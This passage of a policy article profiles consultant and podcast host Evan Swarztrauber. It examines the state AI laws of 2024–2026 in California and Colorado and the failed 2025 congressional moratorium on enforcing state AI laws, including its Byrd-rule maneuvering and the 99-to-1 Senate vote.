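# Evan Swarztrauber on Federal Preemption of State AI Laws and the 2025 Moratorium Fight

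## Swarztrauber and the state AI bills of 2024

Evan Swarztrauber is an American technology and telecommunications policy consultant and a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He hosted The Dynamist, the podcast of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning Washington think tank, during the first serious fight over who should regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. State legislatures acted first. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed. Colorado enacted a law on discrimination by automated systems the same year, then postponed it and replaced it before it took effect. AI companies and many Republicans wanted Congress to override such laws. But in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that, according to the Institute for Law & AI, would have eliminated most targeted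 state AI rules without replacing them.

### From telecom to AI

Swarztrauber's background is in telecom. His Foundation for American Innovation profile page, *Evan Swarztrauber*, starts with a communications job in the New York State Assembly and campaign work in New York City. He then became director of public affairs at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, where he hosted the first episode of what TechFreedom billed as the only podcast devoted to tech policy. At the FCC, he was media adviser to Commissioner Brendan Carr until September 30, 2019, when Chairman Ajit Pai hired him as policy adviser.

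In those years the FCC was trying to override some state and local rules. In December 2017 Pai's commission repealed the federal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic, and declared that states could not write their own. California passed its own in 2018. State senator Scott Wiener recalled in an interview with Capitol Weekly that he wrote that law, and six years later he wrote California's most disputed AI bill. On October 1, 2019, Swarztrauber's second day in Pai's office, a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the blanket ban on state rules. Carr, meanwhile, had led an order limiting what cities could charge for 5G antenna sites and how long they could take over permits. Eggerton's *Swarztrauber Takes Over as Pai Policy Adviser* quoted an email in which Swarztrauber said he was proud of his small part in Carr's record,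 including the 5G infrastructure reforms. That is little basis for inferring his views on AI, but he had worked at an agency that tried to override state law and had seen a court partly reject the attempt.

After the FCC, he became a senior vice president at AxAdvocacy, a public affairs agency, and a senior fellow at FAI, working on broadband and telecom. In January 2025 he launched his own firm, CorePoint Strategies. He told Oprysko and Lippman (2025), in *MAGA moves in on K Street*, that arguments on the merits are no longer enough to move Congress or an agency, because "everything now is affected by politics." He was speaking as a professional about how tech fights are won, and the remark doesn't show which side he wants to win this one. In April 2025, FAI's profile listed four pieces under his name, on FCC deregulation, Chinese semiconductors, online age verification and a nomination.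 None of them discusses state AI laws. He has since left The Dynamist and now hosts another show, The Center Edge.

Most of what connects Swarztrauber to the AI fights is a set of podcast interviews, and it is hard to infer a host's views from the questions he asks. He may raise an objection because he believes it or because he wants to give the guest something to respond to. The choice of topics and guests is slightly better evidence, but it is still weak when several colleagues share a show. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Dynamist*, a listing of episode descriptions, includes several episodes that FAI colleagues hosted in his place, and one in which he moderated a formal debate on Texas's age-verification law with an advocate on each side.

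The written episode descriptions are unsigned. Some use the first person, such as one for a March 2025 episode on the AI arms race that introduces the guests as "joining me." Swarztrauber probably wrote those, or at least approved them. Most refer to him as "Evan," and it is safer to treat them as FAI's words. Several descriptions of episodes on state technology laws tend to present the states as acting because Congress has not. The one for the January 2023 episode with Carr describes state capitols and courts as filling the void that a deadlocked Congress left on social media. The Texas description notes that Congress had passed nothing on children's online safety in decades, and one for an episode on the right to repair ends with the question of whether Washington might take a state policy nationwide. These descriptions don't take a position on whether states should be acting.

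### Preemption, federalism and the patchwork

American federalism divides power between the national government and the states. States can legislate on health, safety and consumer protection without federal permission. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but one of them is the power to regulate commerce among the states, and nearly all commercial software crosses state lines. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it, which is called federal preemption.

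Congress can preempt state laws explicitly, with a clause specifying which ones are void. Courts can also infer preemption where federal rules occupy a whole field, where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. They are more reluctant to do so in areas that states have traditionally policed. Congress can also choose between a federal floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed, and a ceiling, which bars states from adding requirements.

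Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards, which assumes such standards exist. In 2024 there was no general federal AI statute for the California and Colorado bills to conflict with. The practical objection to the bills was that if fifty legislatures regulated the same technology, companies would face a patchwork of different duties for the same product. The strength of that objection depends a good deal on what the state laws require, and the two best-known bills of 2024 required very different things.

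### California: SB 1047 and its successor

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The bill's final version covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Few if any models met both conditions in 2024. A company that further trained a covered model came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on that training.

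Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harm meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and employees who reported dangers got legal protection. The attorney general could sue, and where a violation led to actual harm or an imminent threat, penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

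Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the burden came down to having a policy, saying what it is, and following it. Critics worried more about lawsuits. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, replied on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exemption for harm done by a computer, so a careless developer could be sued with or without SB 1047.

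The Dynamist discussed the bill on May 21, 2024, the day the state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, as Midha and Harris (2024) noted in *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, written for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. Swarztrauber's guests were both critics of it: Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. The text accompanying the episode, *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024), opens with the remark that states are moving faster than the federal government, then summarizes each side. Supporters want oversight of catastrophic risks, while opponents think the scope is too broad and expect the legal burden to favor incumbents over small and open-source developers. The text links to an article by Mowshowitz for a counterargument, which is fair, though it gives the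 other side less of a hearing than a guest would. Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, had Ball and Calvin on the same program, *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*.

Legislators narrowed the bill over the summer, dropping a planned regulatory division among other changes, while its opponents became more vocal. The senate gave final approval in August by a vote of 30 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by where people use them. He said it would therefore burden basic functions of large models and miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

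Four days later Swarztrauber had Ball, by then a non-resident fellow at FAI, back on The Dynamist with Sam Hammond, FAI's senior economist. The description of *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024) quotes Newsom and then Wiener, who said the veto left the most powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. But it focuses mostly on the politics. It calls the dispute arguably the country's first major political fight over AI, with Nancy Pelosi, Elon Musk, Google and OpenAI all trying to sway one governor, and raises the questions of who holds power in AI politics and what the factions are.

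Swarztrauber may well have written those questions, which fit the work he would soon be doing as a paid adviser on political realignment. But only the descriptions of the two episodes are in print, and no sentence in them can be attributed to him as his own view of SB 1047. Neither description mentions preemption, a patchwork of state laws, or the possibility that Congress should take the matter away from California. Others were already discussing the idea. Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), in a Lawfare interview that August, listed federal versus state regulation among the debates around the bill. Judging by its publicity, The Dynamist in 2024 treated SB 1047 as an argument about whether the bill was any good and who had the power to stop it.

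His guests' opinions are easier to find because they published them. After the veto, Chau stressed in From the New World's *Need to Know* that opposition had come from both parties, and noted that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that month. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball feared that the bill's disappointed supporters would now team up with unions and tech-ethics activists to push for much broader "use-based" regulation, which governs what people do with AI systems.

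Wiener tried again with SB 53, and discussed on Lawfare's podcast what he had learned from his earlier defeat. Newsom signed the new bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier one. It keeps that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops most of its other provisions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and follow it. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

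### Colorado: a law that never started

By then, Colorado had already passed the kind of law that worried Ball. More than 400 AI bills appeared in state legislatures in the first six weeks of 2024, according to an industry count in the National Law Review, and most failed. Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 on May 8, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) called it the first American law to regulate high-risk AI systems comprehensively.

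Colorado's act classed a system as high-risk, regardless of computing power, if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers (who build such systems) and deployers (who use them on people) both had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people by race, sex, disability and similar traits. Developers had to give their customers documentation and publish a list of their high-risk systems. Deployers had more duties. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, from the software industry association SIIA, lists a risk management policy, an impact assessment every year and after each substantial modification, three years of record-keeping,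 and notices to the people affected. Anyone who received an unfavorable decision could correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from much of the paperwork if they did not train the system on their own data. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and private lawsuits were not allowed, as the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* noted. The act was to take effect on February 1, 2026.

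In his signing statement for the act, Polis worried about a patchwork of state rules and said he would prefer a national approach. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025), who would have to enforce the act, told legislators that it had moved through very quickly and was "problematic," and that they should delay it for a year if they could not repair it that session. The repair bill failed, and in a special session that August legislators moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026.

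The act did not last that long. In March 2026 Polis released a draft replacement focused on disclosure, record-keeping and notices, which Covington's *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) described as the latest stage of a multi-year effort. On April 9 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 act as unconstitutional, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) records a pause in enforcement. On May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws as one sign of those fears.

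Colorado's revised law drops the requirements for risk management programs, yearly impact assessments and self-reporting. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation. People must still be told when they are dealing with an automated system, and after a bad outcome they can still ask for corrections and human review. Chambers describes the change as a six-month delay, which puts the new start at the beginning of 2027. Even so, the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement that summer treated the changes as insufficient, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

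No statement by Swarztrauber about Colorado's act has turned up, in an episode description or anywhere else.

### The cost argument

People who make the patchwork argument usually start by counting state AI bills. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported more than 781 pending in March 2025. Longe and Barkley (2025) counted over 1,000 from 45 states by July, and a blog post, *US States Pass AI Laws Despite Federal Pushback* (2026), gives 1,561 for March 2026. These totals show how much lobbyists have to read, but they count proposals, which companies don't have to comply with. Connecticut's big AI bill of 2024, for example, failed after the governor threatened to veto it.

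Complying with each new law also costs money, because a company needs a lawyer to interpret it, someone to change the product or the paperwork, and someone to keep the records. Reason (2025) quotes Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who expects a patchwork of state laws to impose "substantial costs" without protecting consumers much.

The argument also holds that state laws burden small companies more than large ones. Much of the cost is fixed, and a small company pays about as much as a large one to find out what a statute means. If, hypothetically, ten states each had a law that cost $100,000 a year to follow, the $1 million total would be half the annual revenue of a startup that takes in $2 million, but only 0.001% of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 billion. Thierer made this argument to Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a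 Crossroads"*, quoting a line that "paperwork favors the powerful," and argued that the Constitution gives Congress the job of clearing such barriers between states.

The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it describes these two bills less well because both tried to spare small firms. A $2 million startup would not have reached SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs. At least for direct costs, this weakens the objection, reported in the first Dynamist description, that SB 1047's compliance burdens and legal risks would favor incumbents over smaller and open-source developers. Colorado is a better example for Thierer's side, because its small-business exemption covered certain deployers but not small developers.

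It also matters whether state laws conflict or only differ. Suppose Newsom had signed SB 1047 and Colorado had kept its 2024 act. A company in San Francisco spends $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations, uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants, and sells the tool to employers in Denver. California would require the company to write a safety protocol, test whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, pay an auditor, and report incidents within 72 hours. Colorado would require it to give the employers documentation on the tool's data, limits and bias testing, publish a list of its high-risk systems, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it learns that the tool has discriminated. The employers would do their own impact assessments. The two states' requirements overlap very little, so the company would have to pay for both sets of work. But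 it could comply with both laws, because Colorado's forbids nothing that California's requires.

Suppose Colorado also banned companies from collecting applicants' race, while a third state required bias tests that cannot be run without it. The company could no longer sell the same tool, run the same way, in both states, and spending more on lawyers would not resolve that conflict. An intermediate case, between overlap and conflict, probably causes the most everyday irritation. Two states want the same kind of assessment but define "high-risk" or "discrimination" differently, so one document won't satisfy both. Lee, in *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws*, warns of "overlapping or conflicting rules," and the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* says California's ambitions "could collide" with other states' laws. Overlap is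 easier to demonstrate than conflict, and California's and Colorado's flagship bills did not conflict with each other.

The usual reply is that other industries already operate under state laws that differ. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, point to cars, toys, food and drugs, all of which states regulate in their own ways, and add that AI companies already comply with stricter rules in Europe. Privacy is perhaps the closest comparison, since there were 18 state privacy laws by mid-2024 and software companies kept selling in all those states. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, goes further and favors the variety, arguing that independent legislatures working in parallel will try things that a single regulator never would.

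The reply answers the claim that a patchwork is unbearable. It is weaker against the claim that a patchwork is wasteful, since an industry can cope with a cost and still be right to complain about it. Several of the examples also involve a good deal of federal law. The federal government approves new drugs and sets car emission standards, which states other than California generally cannot replace with their own. Those industries suggest that states can add rules to a federal minimum, which is roughly what Weinberg asks for. Insurance is a better example of states acting largely alone. States have been its main regulators for generations, and insurers file paperwork in each one, helped by model laws that state regulators draft together. State lawmakers tried something similar with AI. Colorado's act came out of a bipartisan working group of about 30 legislators from different states, and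 Connecticut's failed bill closely resembled it.

No one seems to have measured the size of the problem, and there could hardly be a measurement for the laws that started the argument, since SB 1047 never became law and Colorado's first act never took effect. The closest available number is Bloomberg Government's figure of $227 million for the whole AI governance industry in early 2025. That is far less than AI companies spend on computing, but it leaves out the time of in-house lawyers and engineers, and it doesn't separate work on state laws from other governance work. It also can't show what Colorado cost the firms that spent two years preparing for impact assessments the state then abolished. Those firms' trouble came from one legislature changing its mind, which Congress can also do.

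## The ten-year moratorium in Congress, May to July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans responded to the patchwork of state AI laws by proposing to bar states from enforcing them for ten years, without writing national rules to replace them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the proposal on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, as the National Law Review reported, and on May 22 the full House passed the bill containing it by 215 to 214. That bill, H.R. 1 or the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act," was President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts, so the close vote is poor evidence of what House members thought about AI.

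### Section 43201

The provision, Section 43201, gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. It also barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the definitions, which were broad. An AI model was a software component that used computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn defined inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making."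 That covers a lot of software that few people would call AI, such as a statistical credit score. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, led the opposition there. She pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still pass AI laws but would have little reason to pass laws they couldn't enforce.

The moratorium had two exceptions. The first exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The House added this exception after the committee vote, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The second exempted laws that met three conditions. The law's main purpose and effect had to be to help people deploy or adopt AI. It could not impose substantive requirements on AI, such as documentation or civil liability, unless federal law also did or a general law treated comparable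 non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and equal.

Supporters said this left ordinary law alone. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, listed the parts as separate exceptions, so that a consumer protection statute would survive if it treated AI like anything else. But the bill joined the three parts with "and," and the main purpose of a fraud law isn't to speed up the adoption of AI, so read literally, the exception protected little besides deregulation. A court could still have spared such a law, because a general fraud law arguably doesn't "regulate" AI, and Frazier and Thierer note that judges' usual reluctance to find preemption might have helped. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, acknowledges some debate about the exact scope, but reads the House version as essentially barring enforcement of virtually any state or local law regulating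 AI. He lists the carve-out for "generally applicable" laws, which affect AI only incidentally and treat it like other technologies, among the changes made during the fight that followed.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, limits debate and needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule bars provisions from these bills if they have no effect on the budget, or if their effect is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions comply, and keeping one that doesn't takes 60 votes.

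A flat ban on state laws was an obvious target for a procedural challenge. Frazier and Thierer report that supporters defended it as part of the $500 million modernization program and argued that a single national market would produce growth and therefore tax revenue. The second argument would let almost any economic law through. Even Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who said the country couldn't have "a patchwork of 50 states," was unsure the House ban would survive Senate procedure, according to a wire story on MarketBeat.

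Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium. His June 5 text tied it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for broadband networks through grants to the states. Swarztrauber had worked on broadband for years. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. This version was much easier to defend under the Byrd rule because Congress decides who gets federal money in every budget. The parliamentarian accepted it over the weekend of June 21.

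The change also meant that the provision no longer preempted state laws in the strict sense, because a state could turn down the money and keep enforcing them. The provision's effect therefore depended largely on how much money a state would lose. *Ted Cruz bill*, a news report on the June text, said the whole $42 billion program was at stake. Cruz then said that only $500 million in new funding was at stake, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Split evenly among fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, while BEAD's full $42.45 billion comes to about $849 million each. A state that cared about its AI laws could probably give up $10 million, but very few could give up $849 million.

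Cantwell's side disputed Cruz's reading of his own text. A fact sheet on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the bill let the agency running BEAD cancel funding it had already committed to states and then recommit it with the AI condition attached. It added that the condition covered money awarded "under this section," meaning the entire BEAD statute. The drafting gives the second point some support. The later compromise, which the U.S. Senate posted as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, wrote its AI provisions directly into the section of law that created BEAD. Nobody found out whether the Commerce Department would have used such a power or whether courts would have allowed it.

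If only $500 million was exposed, as Cruz said, California could have given up its share and kept regulating, and the patchwork would have survived in the states whose laws AI companies minded most. The provision would have worked much better if Cantwell was right that more money was at risk.

### Cruz's case

Cruz raised the idea of a moratorium at a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him it was "very difficult to imagine us figuring out how to comply" with fifty sets of rules. In June, Cruz's office said the aim was to stop states "from strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation." Texas, Cruz's home state, enacted an AI law less than three weeks later.

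Supporters' other main argument was that state and local laws were slowing American AI companies and making it harder for them to compete with Chinese ones (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee, had defended the original ban in similar terms, telling colleagues that state AI laws could "jeopardize our technological leadership," the IAPP reported.

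This argument depends on state laws slowing developers down. Bullock thinks frontier AI should ideally be regulated mainly by the federal government, and he grants that early rules can lock a technology into a bad path. But he wrote in November 2025 that the state laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers, so the worry about overregulation was legitimate but speculative. The China argument also applies to far fewer laws than the provision did. It fits bills on frontier models fairly well, and ARI (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that both the House and Senate versions would have curbed bills like SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. But Cantwell's list of affected laws also includes rules on deepfakes in political advertising, limits on state agencies' own use of AI, and city bans on rent-setting software, such as Philadelphia's, which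 has no obvious connection to competition with China.

Supporters had precedents for removing state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Frazier and Thierer cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state barriers to entry in telecom, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Bullock accepts that this kind of deregulation can be good policy, citing the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services." But that act left in place state laws on airport zoning, pilot licensing and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Bullock could find no precedent for preempting such a broad class of state law without replacing it, and the ones Frazier and Thierer cite don't really qualify.

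### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed Cruz's text partly because of its effect on state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Tennessee had also passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, which protects people's voices against imitation and which Nashville's music industry had championed. On Sunday, June 29, she announced a deal with Cruz. States would accept a five-year pause in exchange for access to the $500 million, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, with new exemptions for laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness).

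The carve-outs had a condition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* quotes the text, which exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on the listed subjects, and common law, where they could address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." The listed laws were fairly safe if this condition applied only to common law, but if it applied to all the exempted laws, a company could challenge a child safety law by arguing that it burdened AI too heavily.

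The Institute for Law & AI thought they qualified everything, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. It relied partly on a comma and partly on the common-sense argument that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so the limit would have little effect if it applied only to common law. The AFL-CIO, the labor federation, objected that the deal was in one way worse than the original, because even long-standing common law would now have to pass the test. Nathan Calvin had defended SB 1047 by saying that the common law makes no exception for harm done by computers, but the compromise might have created one.

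Three state laws show how much turned on the wording.

Both texts covered Colorado's 2024 act, which set duties for developers and users of high-risk AI systems, because it regulated AI directly and relied on civil enforcement. The House version would have suspended the act, which had not yet taken effect, for ten years. The compromise would have suspended it for five years if Colorado took the money, since a law written only for AI systems is hardly "generally applicable." A job applicant whom an algorithm had unfairly rejected would have had only ordinary discrimination law to rely on.

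On June 12, 2025, while the Senate was considering Cruz's text, Maine enacted a law requiring companies to tell consumers they are dealing with a chatbot if it might pass for a human. The House version would almost certainly have blocked the law, because its requirement applies only to AI. It is less clear whether the compromise would have. The compromise had a carve-out for laws about deception, and one line of disclosure can hardly be an "undue" burden. But the burden falls only on businesses that use chatbots, so it may well be "disproportionate." Cantwell's office counted the law among those that would be blocked.

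The compromise was supposed to settle whether Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, which was uncertain under the House text. The act protects a voice against simulation by any means, so it looks general, but Cantwell warned that laws of this type could be preempted because they single out AI. The compromise explicitly named voice and likeness. The Institute for Law & AI still concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect probably wouldn't be protected, because nearly all of the ELVIS Act's burden falls on AI companies. I think the odds were somewhat better than that, since judges don't like to read a list of exemptions in a way that exempts nothing on it. But Tennessee would still have had to win that argument in court to keep a law it already had.

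### Ninety-nine to one

The deal lasted about a day. Late on Monday, June 30, Blackburn called the language "unacceptable" because it did less for children than the Kids Online Safety Act, News From The States reported. That federal bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Blackburn filed an amendment to replace the compromise with the bill's text. She then joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the AI section.

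Early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes, Cruz withdrew the compromise. He spoke at 4:04 a.m., and by 4:24 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Cruz also voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it and later voted against the whole bill. H.R. 1 passed the Senate that day by 51 to 50 and became law on July 4 with no mention of state AI laws.

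Not all of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium opposed preemption. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" with her support. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws, and blamed the defeat on how reconciliation had shaped the proposal.

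A rough count puts the real opposition in the low fifties. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted the provision out, they needed four Republicans. News From The States named Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson as likely votes against the moratorium, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists Susan Collins among the sponsors of the amendment to strike it. Blackburn brought the total to 52. The 51 without her would have been just enough, but only if the compromise had won over none of the other four Republicans. So "passed easily" is probably too generous, but the contest was close until Blackburn abandoned the compromise.

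After that, a senator who voted to keep the provision would have publicly opposed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general and gained nothing. Senators who supported preemption therefore voted to remove the provision, but they did not change their position. Guthrie said afterwards, "We're still gonna work it."

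## Conservative objections and Swarztrauber's July 2025 post-mortem

On July 9, 2025, five days after H.R. 1 became law without the moratorium, Swarztrauber released a 69-minute episode of The Dynamist called "A Post-Mortem on a Moratorium." His guests were his FAI colleagues James Wallner, vice president for policy, and Luke Hogg, director of technology policy. The only written account of the episode is FAI's unsigned description, which doesn't show what Swarztrauber argued or how his guests answered him.

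In that description FAI called Cruz's use of broadband money "clever" and the outcome "a decisive defeat for the tech industry." Calling the tactic clever doesn't necessarily mean FAI wanted it to succeed. "Decisive" looks too strong, given how close the contest was until Blackburn left the deal. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, also reads the 99-to-1 vote as a clear rejection. But on November 24, FAI itself wrote that the ban "came close."

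FAI also wrote that the fight had exposed tensions over federalism, corporate power, and whether conservatives would override state authority to help American technology companies compete. It added that the "resounding rejection" suggested many would not. The vote can't show that, since even Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Conservatives' statements from May and June, when the outcome was still open, are better evidence.

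### What the objectors said

Josh Hawley of Missouri said that states should be free to try different regimes. Justice Louis Brandeis made the same argument in 1932, when he wrote that a state can serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Other states can copy Utah's approach to AI if it works, and a failure would harm only Utah.

Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House bill, but in early June she announced that she hadn't known the AI provision was in it, and that she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the provision still in it. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so hers would have been enough to defeat it. She exaggerated when she complained that the provision would do away with federalism for ten years, because American federalism has always let Congress override states on interstate commerce. She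 also argued, more practically, that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and that states would be unable to act whatever happened.

In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) argued that states were "standing in the gap" because Congress had failed to set national standards. She cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, Arkansas's action against sexually explicit AI images of real people, and North Dakota's ban on using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people. She was mostly right about Congress, but that spring it had passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The House version of the moratorium also exempted laws with criminal penalties, and that exemption probably applied to North Dakota's ban, since stalking is normally a crime.

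The same exemption weakens the claim in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (Tutor, 2025) that the moratorium would "paralyze" state efforts to protect children online, because states could still have prosecuted people for AI-generated abuse material under criminal law. However, the House version gave much less protection to civil rules on how companies design products that children use.

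Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and others around him argued that companies that had spent years suppressing conservative speech did not deserve an exemption from state law. On Bannon's show, War Room, the lawyer Mike Davis said AI companies could "just ignore" laws in Florida and Texas that make it harder to censor conservatives. Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, included the remark in a collection of Republican objections. Davis's reading of the text was plausible, because those laws limit how social media platforms moderate posts, platforms moderate largely with automated systems, and the House definitions were very broad. But courts had already blocked most of both laws, so the moratorium would have changed little in practice.

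Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter that praised the rest of the bill and asked Congress to drop the AI provision. The attorneys general who signed the other letter came from both parties and would have had to stop enforcing the laws. Officials seldom welcome losing power, which is a reason to discount both letters a little. But Colorado Governor Jared Polis had the same interest and supported the moratorium. AEI, a conservative think tank, found it remarkable that he now wanted Congress to suspend the state AI act he had signed.

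The objectors would want different things from a second attempt. Greene wanted less federal power, so a well-written national law probably wouldn't satisfy her. Blackburn wanted states left alone until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and described state laws as trial runs from which Congress could choose the best. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal licensing system for advanced AI in 2023. Cochrane (2025) of the Heritage Foundation complained in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* that the moratorium would sideline states, and he added in the version Fox News ran that there were "no federal safeguards to replace them." Except for Greene's, these objections are largely to preemption without a replacement, and Congress could meet them by writing one.

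### The case for a national market

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed the idea of a moratorium in 2024, according to AEI. His main constitutional argument was that regulating interstate commerce is Congress's responsibility. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, said more bluntly that people who invoked "states' rights" against the moratorium misunderstood the Constitution.

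Supporters also appealed to history. The National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) compares state AI laws with the trade disputes of the 1780s, which the national government was too weak to stop, and quotes a letter from James Madison to Thomas Jefferson. Two differences weaken the comparison. In Madison's example, a lenient state undercut a strict one when Connecticut responded to Massachusetts's retaliation against British trade policy by opening its ports. Conservatives who complain about California describe the reverse, a strict state whose rules spread. States in the 1780s also tried to profit at their neighbors' expense, whereas SB 1047 would have fallen hardest on California's own companies.

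### Do large states legislate for everyone?

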